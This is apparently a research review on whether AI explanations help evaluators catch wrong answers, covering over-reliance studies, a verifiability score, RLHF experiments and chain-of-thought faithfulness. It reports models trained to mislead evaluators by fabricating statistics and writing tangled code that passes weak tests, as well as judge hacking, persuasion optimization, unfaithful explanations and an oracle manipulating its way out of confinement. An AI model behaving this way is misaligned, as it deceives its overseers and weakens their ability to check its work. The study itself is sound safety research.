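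The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved participants' accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these were mostly reviews people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI fail on easy cases and start to rely on it less.

A later experiment separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer more cleanly. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors' comments to students were effective praise, which is specific and credits effort instead of talent. Each participant judged some comments without help, some with only a yes-or-no label from GPT-4, and some with the label and written reasoning. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 comments in each condition.

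Averaged over both groups, participants working without help gave the same verdict as GPT-4 on 76.3% of the comments it had labeled correctly and 52.6% of those it had labeled wrongly. Seeing the label raised these figures to 83.0% and 70.8%, and adding the reasoning raised them to 86.5% and 77.4%. The reasoning therefore increased acceptance of wrong labels by about twice as many percentage points as acceptance of right ones. Because right labels were four times as common, accuracy still rose from 72.3% to 73.7%, though the difference was not significant. Participants who followed every label would have scored 80%.

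Each condition had only four wrong labels, and the researchers made sure the first five labels were right so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in the AI. Both choices may have inflated trust, but they applied equally with and without the reasoning.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. They gave 320 participants short tables of facts about people and asked them to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Some participants saw only a prediction from GPT-4o. Others also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

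No style of explanation changed accuracy significantly, although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme style seemed to have no effect, perhaps because readers found it overdone. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

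Participants in this experiment already had every fact that the model had, so the explanation could only add guidance on how to weigh those facts. A table of study hours and absences doesn't determine whether a student passes, so it is hard to see what a careful reader could have checked.

### When people can see the evidence

Fact-checking is a more promising case, because an explanation can refer to sources that settle the question. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with ChatGPT, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that people had written to be hard to verify, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons", which is true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw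 ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation it had written from the same passages.

People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanations to 74%. People with explanations took 1.0 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for people with passages.

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, but they agreed with ChatGPT more often, whether it was right or wrong. They agreed with it on 87% of the claims it had judged correctly and 65% of those it had judged wrongly, so their accuracy on the second set was well below chance. People who read the passages, without seeing ChatGPT's verdict, reached the same conclusion as ChatGPT on 79% of the first set and 46% of the second. Their agreement was therefore much better evidence that ChatGPT was right.

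Si and colleagues did not test a verdict without an explanation, so some of the over-reliance may come from the verdict itself. That share could be large, since the label alone accounted for most of the increase in the praise experiment. But participants' comments suggest that the explanations also contributed. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and they said this even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Another common reply was that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

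*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when evaluators get the verdict, the explanation and the evidence together. Each of 208 crowdworkers judged eight claims, and the AI's verdict was wrong on four of them. Everyone saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group got no further explanation, a second got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

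The type of explanation made no significant difference. Without an explanation, people used 72.8% of the right verdicts and 35.5% of the wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, they used 76.1% and 39.5%. With an explanation of the uncertainty, they used 71.4% and 32.1%.

The table below compares the three experiments with separate acceptance rates. Where evaluators saw no AI verdict, "accepted" means their own answer matched the AI's.

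| Experiment | What the evaluators saw | Right answers accepted (*c*) | Wrong answers accepted (*s*) | *c*/*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 51% | 1.20 |
| | Claim and Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 1.72 |
| | Claim, AI verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tutor's comment only | 76.3% | 52.6% | 1.45 |
| | Comment and AI label | 83.0% | 70.8% | 1.17 |
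| | Comment, AI label and reasoning | 86.5% | 77.4% | 1.12 |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence and AI verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.05 |
| | The same, with the verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.93 |
| | The same, with the uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.22 |

The ratios are comparable only within each experiment. Some participants could refuse a verdict by choosing "do more research" instead of calling it wrong, which probably lowered both rates. The largest improvement within any experiment came from the Wikipedia passages. In the praise experiment, AI advice made participants slightly more accurate but made their agreement less informative, and adding written reasoning moved the results slightly further in the same direction.

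An older experiment separates evidence from argument. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some had only the story. Others also had short excerpts that human writers had selected to support each answer, which they could click to see in the story. A third condition added the writers' arguments for the two answers. The writers earned a bonus whenever a crowdworker chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, so they had more reason to mislead than the AI systems above.

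The researchers sorted the questions into three sets by how they had picked the wrong option. Across the sets, accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with the excerpts, and 67.7% to 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. In every set, accuracy was lower with the arguments than with the excerpts alone. People who said they read the excerpts did significantly better than people who said they didn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments. People may not have had enough time to use the arguments, although in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the limit made little difference when people had the arguments.

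Every ten extra words in an argument also raised its answer's chance of being chosen by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Mark Steyvers and colleagues similarly found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people who saw AI explanations overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

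### Scoring a justification by the judgments it produces

These experiments compare kinds of help, but they don't provide a way to rank the explanations that different models write. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed one in April in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. It is meant to measure what they call error verifiability, or how well a justification helps a reader judge whether the answer is right.

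The method uses two conditions. In the answer-only condition, the evaluator sees a question and a proposed answer, such as a number or the letter of an option. In the answer-plus-justification condition, the evaluator also sees the reasoning that the model presented with the answer. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and what the evaluator decided in the answer-only condition:

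- FP (false positive): the answer is wrong, and the evaluator accepted it.
- TN (true negative): the answer is wrong, and the evaluator rejected it.
- FN (false negative): the answer is right, and the evaluator rejected it.
- TP (true positive): the answer is right, and the evaluator accepted it.

For each cell, *v* is the fraction of answers that the evaluator judges correctly when the justification is present. The balanced verifiability score is the plain average:

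*v*_bal = ¼ (*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP)

Equal weights prevent a model from scoring well just because it is usually right. An evaluator who accepts everything gets 0 in the two cells for wrong answers and 1 in the other two, and so scores 0.5. An evaluator who ignores the justification and repeats the earlier decision also scores 0.5, with 0 in the FP and FN cells and 1 in the others.

The score still depends partly on the evaluator's own ability. If an evaluator attempts each question afresh in each condition, with a 70% chance of being right each time, all four cells will be about 0.7 even if the justification is useless. The score is therefore more informative for comparing justifications read by the same evaluators than as an absolute measure.

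Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English. They used 40 competition problems, each with a model's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. Students had at most four minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% of the time with it. Half the answers were wrong, so these figures imply a gap between *c* and *s* of about 67 percentage points without the justification and 62 with it. Each condition had only about 145 judgments, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about four judgments and could easily be chance. This doesn't show that justifications harm good students, but there is no sign that they helped.

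Three small language models, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply immediately, they averaged 55.0% accuracy without the justification and 84.8% with it. This is the most favorable result for explanations in any of these experiments, but the 55.0% is partly an artifact, because the researchers chose the problems so that immediate model judgments without a justification were right about half the time.

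The models also improved without a justification when they could write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their own reasoning before deciding, reaching 85.0%. A justification without this reasoning had helped about as much. With both, they reached 90.8%, which suggests that the justifications contained some useful information that the models' own short reasoning had not produced.

The remaining experiments used models instead of people as evaluators. Zhu and colleagues let the models reason when they had only the answer, but not when they had the justification, because the models' judgments agreed best with the students' under these settings. The agreement was moderate, at about 0.48 and 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

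### More accurate models and less visible errors

To test whether better models write justifications that are easier to check, Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through successive stages of training. One stage was direct preference optimization, which moves a model toward the preferred response in each of many pairs, much as RLHF does but without a separate reward model.

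On grade-school arithmetic problems, preference training raised Tulu's accuracy from 66% to 82%. But of the wrong answers that evaluators would have accepted without a justification, the justification led them to reject 72% before preference training and only 60% afterwards. Across both models and four benchmarks, evaluators became worse at rejecting wrong answers in 14 of 16 such comparisons and better at accepting right answers in 14 of 16, so *c* and *s* both tended to rise. The balanced score, which gives the two kinds of change equal weight, fell on the arithmetic problems for both models and rose somewhat on the other three benchmarks.

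Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all justifications more fluent, which removes cues that would have exposed the wrong ones. This is plausible, and it is an early sign of what happens when models are trained to win approval. But the comparison can't establish the cause, because a more accurate model also makes different mistakes. The easy errors disappear first, and the rest may be harder to spot however the model writes.

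The same difficulty affects their comparison of seven models of different strengths, in which the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% of questions correctly and OLMo 2 answered 56%. When evaluators read the models' justifications, they accepted about 73% of the wrong DeepSeek answers they had rejected without them, compared with 16% for OLMo. DeepSeek's justifications also made evaluators far more willing to accept right answers they had initially rejected.

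These figures are uncertain, partly because the grading software counted a multiple-choice response as wrong if it couldn't find a letter in it. An evaluator who recognized a correct answer in an unusual format would therefore have appeared to be fooled. Qwen3 was also right on 98% of the competition problems, so half its score depends on about four wrong answers out of 200. And the trend had exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90% of those problems and had the highest balanced score of the seven. The safer conclusion is that accuracy doesn't by itself make answers verifiable.

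### Repairs that add information

The problem does not seem to be that justifications are hard to read, because rewriting them did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more precise style, or with redundant material removed, leaving the answer unchanged. On the arithmetic problems, all three styles lowered the balanced score by up to 0.08 for every model they tested. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small and inconsistent.

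Making the text sound less certain didn't help much either. The researchers ranked each model's answers by its own confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to express doubt. Hedging only some answers would have worked best if the models' confidence had predicted their errors, but in most cases hedging all or none worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

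Two other methods worked. In the one for mathematics, a model compared the justification with several alternative responses to the same question, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the justification to mark the doubtful steps. This raised the score for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. It didn't work reliably on factual questions, perhaps because a model that lacks a fact may get it wrong in every response.

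The method that worked for factual questions split the justification into separate claims, had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one, and inserted a visible note beside any claim that was wrong or unverifiable. The score rose by between 0.026 and 0.086, with the largest change for Llama 3.1 on MMLU. Of the wrong answers that evaluators would have accepted without a justification, they caught 29% before the notes were added and 51% after.

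Both methods succeed by doing part of the checking for the evaluator, who then relies on notes that are only as good as the alternative responses or the stronger model behind them. Someone with access to a reliable fact-checking model might do better to ask it about the answer directly. Still, the results show that the original justifications lacked something that better wording couldn't supply.

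### Something to verify, and the means to verify it

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a general account of such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), before most of these experiments. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which explanations rarely do. Describing the AI's reasoning clearly or in detail is not enough.

The claim that explanations help when evaluators can verify them is a real prediction only if one asks beforehand what each explanation contains that the evaluator could look up or recompute. Otherwise, one could decide afterwards that whatever helped must have been verifiable, which would make the claim true by definition. Read as a prediction, it fits the results quite well. Arguments about whether a student will pass, or whether a tutor's remark is good praise, contain very little that an evaluator could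 look up or recompute, and neither kind helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The excerpts from the stories could be checked with one click, and they did help. A written solution to a competition problem can be recomputed line by line, and it helped the hurried model evaluators a great deal.

But the same solutions didn't help the students, probably because they could already work out most of the answers. An explanation has to contain something the evaluator can check and didn't already know, and how much it contains depends on the evaluator's skill. Evaluators who can nearly solve the problem gain little from the solution, while those who can't follow the steps can only trust it. If so, explanations should help most when evaluators can check each step but couldn't have found them all. None of these experiments varied skill finely enough to test this.

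Professional training is not a reliable sign of that skill. The trained tutors in the praise experiment were no better than the other participants at judging comments without help (69.6% against 71.4%). They were more skeptical of the bare labels, following 66% of the wrong ones, while the others followed 76%. When the labels came with reasoning, the tutors followed 75% of the wrong ones and the others 80%, and the difference was no longer significant. The reasoning seems to have weakened the tutors' skepticism without giving them a better basis for judgment.

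Readers can't tell an accurate quotation from a false one without access to the source. In the Neptune experiment, ChatGPT's explanations often quoted Wikipedia, but participants couldn't see the passages. When Si and colleagues gave another group both the explanations and the passages, with citations linking the two, over-reliance fell. This group was still no more accurate than people who had only the passages.

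The clearest benefit of explanations in these experiments is that they save people the time of reading sources. ChatGPT's explanations cut the time per claim by 60% with no loss of overall accuracy. That may be worthwhile for someone who checks many unimportant claims and can tolerate some errors, but it is less so for someone who needs to catch the AI's mistakes, because people would have found those mistakes while reading the sources. Explanations also don't always save time. In the praise experiment, where the material was only a sentence or two long, adding the reasoning to the label increased the average time per comment from about 6 seconds to 11.

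People also may not use an explanation to check the AI's answer, even when they could. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information. Among those who saw explanations, 17% of the people judging reviews said they had used them to validate the AI's decisions, compared with 2% of those answering logic questions. The logic questions came with real arguments, which offered more to examine than highlighted words but took more work to check.

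People seem more likely to check the evidence when it is easy to reach. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed an AI answer's links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. When the documents were on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Explanations reduced this checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The reduced checking did not measurably worsen their decisions, perhaps because most of them still read some of the evidence, and several said they had caught errors by comparing it with the explanation.

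Even then, participants could not check where the evidence came from, because the researchers had removed the source names so that familiarity would not influence them. Some tried to guess a document's reliability from its format, its language and, most often, whether it contained statistics. One participant, despite seeing no source names, reported usually siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources".

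## What happens when the explainer is rewarded for being believed?

Suppose a developer uses the evaluator's verdicts as the training reward. For each question, the model produces several answers with explanations, the evaluator accepts some of them, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the accepted ones. Whether an answer is correct affects the reward only if it affects the evaluator's verdict.

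When the evaluator spots a mistake and rejects the answer, training makes explanations of that kind rarer. The remaining wrong answers are increasingly ones whose mistakes this evaluator misses. Training also removes whatever made the evaluator doubt right answers. Both *c* and *s* tend to rise, and *s* usually has more room to rise.

In the earlier example of 900 right answers in 1,000, *c* was 0.95 and *s* was 0.60, so about 93% of accepted answers were right. Suppose training raises *c* to 0.98 and *s* to 0.95 without changing the answers. The evaluator then accepts 882 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so 90.3% of accepted answers are right, compared with 90.0% if the evaluator accepted every answer without reading an explanation. The evaluator's acceptance rate rises from 91.5% to 97.7%, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

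The incentive to be accurate also shrinks as the model gets better at defending wrong answers. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of acceptance by *c* − *s*, which is 0.35 before training and 0.03 afterwards.

An incentive of 0.35 is substantial, and a model that finds right answers more easily than it disguises wrong ones may become more accurate instead. Which of the two happens is an empirical question.

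### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, answered questions about them by choosing between two options, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve competition-style problems.

For the questions, the reward came from one of two models, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare AI responses. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

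The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The evaluators' verdicts changed, even though the model's accuracy stayed nearly the same in all three setups.

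| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing. On the programs, evaluators' approval and error rates rose by almost exactly the same amount while the share of correct programs stayed flat, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

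After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The trained coding model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find because the code was laid out more clearly.

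When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and evaluators were misled far less. This suggests that the reward was the cause, but the setup had a problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the original study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the question-answering model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left out information needed for the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were never given the passage. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

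The critics reran the automated part of the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward went up. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

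Chandna and colleagues have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF. A reward model that can't see the passage has little means of preferring right answers, so *c* − *s* starts near zero. Even if it did prefer them, the model being trained couldn't respond to that preference without seeing the passage. The original result describes training on questions that neither model can settle. That is a narrower finding, but it covers many of the questions people would most like explained. The critics also didn't repeat the human evaluations. A model that is right 72% of the time may still defend its wrong answers more convincingly than before, and nobody has measured whether this one does.

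### Newer evidence, mostly from model judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. A model with 1.5 billion parameters became no more accurate on held-out problems when it was rewarded for acceptance by a larger judge model, but improved by 5.4 percentage points when it was rewarded for correct answers. In one case the judge accepted a fluent solution whose last line added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. An even smaller model showed no clear gain under either reward, so the comparison is uninformative for that model.

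*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the language a model used after RLHF. More than 80% of the model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. This result is consistent with the decline in error verifiability that Zhu and colleagues found after preference training, but it doesn't show how often people accepted wrong answers.

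An explanation can mislead a judge even when the model that wrote it wasn't trying to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers with and without explanations. On average, a plain justification cut the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one cut it by 12.5. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible one was added, compared with 10% for an empty explanation that offered no support. The similar averages for plain and persuasive explanations don't show that training a model to persuade is harmless, because prompting for persuasion is a much weaker push than training for it.

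Good instructions seem only to delay misleading arguments when a model is rewarded solely for being believed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes giving some versions of a model guidance on honest strategies or examples to imitate, then rewarding the model for shifting a receiver's beliefs. The benefit wore off during training, and the models soon went back to misleading strategies.

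### Persuasion without an answer key

The training experiments used small models. The best evidence of what stronger models can do to people concerns opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, three on British policy questions and one on charitable giving. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who picked the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for changing minds. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

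The policy questions had no answer key, so someone who changed their mind hadn't necessarily made a mistake, and *c* and *s* can't be calculated from these shifts. On a question with a right answer, the truth may be easier to defend. The effects also faded, with the shift produced by AI shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

One finding still applies here, because the individual claims in these conversations could be checked even though the policies couldn't. The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. However, participants earned a flat rate for a conversation, and an evaluator whose job is to catch errors might be more careful.

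People can be persuaded of a wrong answer even when a question has a right one. In an experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers toward a given answer. Their accuracy rose when it argued for the right answer and fell when it argued for a wrong one. In both cases it was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed, although its influence weakened over repeated interactions.

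### Fewer bits, less room for influence

An older idea in AI safety is to let an untrusted system say very little, rather than ask it for explanations, because it might manipulate whoever reads its answers.

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible output would lead to its release from confinement. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the designers believe to be safe, which at the extreme contains just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, designers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter answers.

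Splitting a long answer into short ones doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits but want one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but combining two safe messages may produce a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the split only if the designers can verify and reward the first oracle's half before consulting the second. Each oracle must also optimize only the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers.

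The reward in this scheme depends on later events, so nobody has to judge an argument. If the oracle names the stock that will do best next week, its reward depends on where that stock ranks at the end of the week. If it names the most promising research project, funders can back that project and a randomly chosen one, and compare the results. The method fails when an answer causes itself to come true, as a published stock pick might. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), more freedom of phrasing makes this worse because the oracle can look for wording that makes a prediction self-fulfilling.

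An oracle limited to yes or no can send only two messages. Requiring an explanation removes that limit, because a writer with just two acceptable words at each of 200 positions can choose among 2^200 messages, or about 1.6 × 10^60.

Suppose a system can attach any explanation from a set *M* to its answer, and it always picks the one that a fixed evaluator is most likely to accept. Let *s* be the highest acceptance rate that any explanation in *M* achieves for a wrong answer, and *c* the highest for a right answer. Adding explanations to *M* can raise these rates but can't lower them, so a larger *M* makes acceptance more informative only if it raises *c* by a larger factor than *s*. An evaluator who gets 70% of questions right without explanations already has a ratio of 2.3 between the two rates, so explanations help only if *c*/*s* is higher than that.

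They do so easily when a reliable check keeps *s* near zero however large *M* becomes, as with a satisfying assignment or a Lean proof. This also largely avoids the problem of influence, because a program can read the certificate, even if it is millions of lines long, and give the person only one bit indicating whether it passed.

An explanation in ordinary text can also be better than a bare answer if the evaluator can check the parts that matter, or if the explainer is honest. The bare answer is better when the evaluator can't check anything important in the explanation, the system is good at being believed, and the evaluator will learn whether the answer was right soon enough for that to be useful. If the evaluator won't learn this in time, restricting the system to one bit limits manipulation but doesn't make the answer trustworthy. For example, a false "yes" to "Is this plan safe?" fits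 in one bit and could do enormous harm.

Short prose is a weak compromise because fifty words still give an AI far more room to persuade than one bit does. Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed the AI down and cut its messages from 294 words to about 55, roughly what the debaters wrote. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over debaters who had practiced against it. But it still matched those debaters, who shifted opinion by 9.7 points, so it kept about 70% of its effect.

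### Who chooses the answer?

Researchers often test one-sided explanations through consultancy, in which an advisor argues to a judge for one answer, which may be wrong. The design does not specify who picks the answer, though this matters a great deal.

In assigned consultancy, the experimenters randomly choose which answer the advisor argues for, so it argues for the wrong one half the time regardless of what it believes. A judge who always accepts the advisor's answer is right 50% of the time, and any accuracy above that comes from telling good arguments from bad ones. If the advisor were usually correct, a judge could score well just by deferring, and it would be hard to see whether one method of supervision supplies more information than another. A researcher who had used the assigned design defended it on these grounds in a reply to Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024).

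Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed letting the advisor choose which answer to give. In training, the advisor gets more reward the more likely the judge thinks its answer is to be right. After training, users accept the answer it chooses. Roger notes that this is close to ordinary RLHF. Wen's question-answering experiment has much the same form.

His case for open consultancy is the best argument that rewarding belief can produce truth. Suppose a judge accepts the advisor's arguments for right answers 55% of the time and its arguments for wrong answers 50% of the time, and the advisor can't predict which arguments will succeed. Under assigned consultancy, the judge is right only 52.5% of the time. But an advisor free to choose its answer is believed most often if it always defends the right one. If it knows the answers and training teaches it this strategy, every answer it picks will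 be correct, even though the judge can barely tell good arguments from bad.

If the two percentages are swapped, the same advisor picks the wrong answer every time. One commenter saw no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing to a non-expert who hears only one side, since one can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational. Roger agrees that the method fails once AI systems can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, but thinks the point at which this begins is an empirical question.

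The method can also fail if the judge learns to rely too much on the advisor's record. A judge trained alongside a usually correct advisor may come to accept everything, and then every explanation earns full reward. Roger proposes that the judge score each explanation as if a coin flip had decided which side the advisor argued for.

Open consultancy is the fairer test of "just ask for an explanation", because people who ask an AI system a question let it choose the answer. The wrong answers they get are ones the system mistook for right or found easier to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use open consultancy as their baseline because forcing an advisor to defend an answer it would reject can make consultancy look worse than it is.

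Assigned consultancy is still useful for testing the stronger claim that explanations work whichever answer the explainer defends. In an open test, where the explainer chooses its own answers, a very accurate explainer may give only a few wrong ones, and none on the questions where evaluators would most easily believe a false answer.

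## Does the explanation have to match how the model reached its answer?

An evaluator can use an explanation as proof or as testimony. A proof's validity depends only on its content. The divisor 83 shows that 8,051 is not prime, even if the model found it by luck. Testimony describes how the model reached its answer, and it is useful only if that description is true. Suppose a hiring system turns someone down and writes, "I rejected this applicant because of the gap in employment." The evaluator can confirm the gap from the résumé, but not whether it caused the rejection. If the applicant's age caused it instead, the explanation is false as testimony.

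An explanation can show that an answer is correct without describing how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table, which covers sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60, with features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That explanation left out the lookup table, but it still shows that the sum is 95, which is enough for an evaluator who only wants the sum.

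Most short answers need some of each.

| Short answer | What the evaluator can check as proof | What the evaluator has to take as testimony |
|---|---|---|
| "This number is not prime" | A divisor | Nothing |
| "This claim is false" | A passage in a reliable source that contradicts it | That the model didn't leave out sources that support the claim |
| "This code is unsafe" | An input that makes it do damage | Nothing |
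| "This code is safe" | A formal proof, if one exists for the right specification | Otherwise, that the model looked for dangerous behavior and found none |
| "Draft B is better" | Specific errors in draft A | Which qualities decided the comparison |
| "Reject this applicant" | The gap in the résumé | That the gap led to the rejection |

When a model answers that something doesn't exist, evaluators tend to have to rely on its report of its own search, such as "I looked and found nothing." These answers also usually lack a short proof that evaluators could check.

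Whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning also matters for catching honest mistakes, because a mistake in that reasoning can show up only if the explanation includes the part that went wrong. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left this match out of their verifiability score, which depends only on readers' judgments. That is the right standard for a proof, but an explanation could meet it without giving the rejected applicant the system's actual reason for rejecting her.

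### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A faithful explanation reports the considerations that actually produced the answer, though it doesn't have to list every internal computation. Barez and colleagues ask that it identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another. Most of the research is about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer.

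*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks the requirement into three conditions. The written reasoning must be sufficient for the answer, changing the reasoning must change the answer, and the reasoning must not omit anything in the prompt that mattered. These conditions are logically independent, so testing only one can reveal unfaithful reasoning but can't show that reasoning is faithful.

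In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations leave out what influenced their answers. They put example questions in the prompt, with the options ordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and according to Barez and colleagues accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whatever answer the model had chosen, even when it was wrong.

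Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests to see whether its answers changed. In one experiment they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, and in another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

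The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning helped the model in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, and paraphrasing it made little difference to accuracy. The benefit therefore seemed to come from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording.

On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models often give less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) casts doubt on that reading. The measure had also made the weakest models look unfaithful, mostly because they favored certain answer choices. Their unfaithfulness scores were low after correction for this preference.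 Large models may keep their answers because they already know them, and they can still give valid arguments for those answers.

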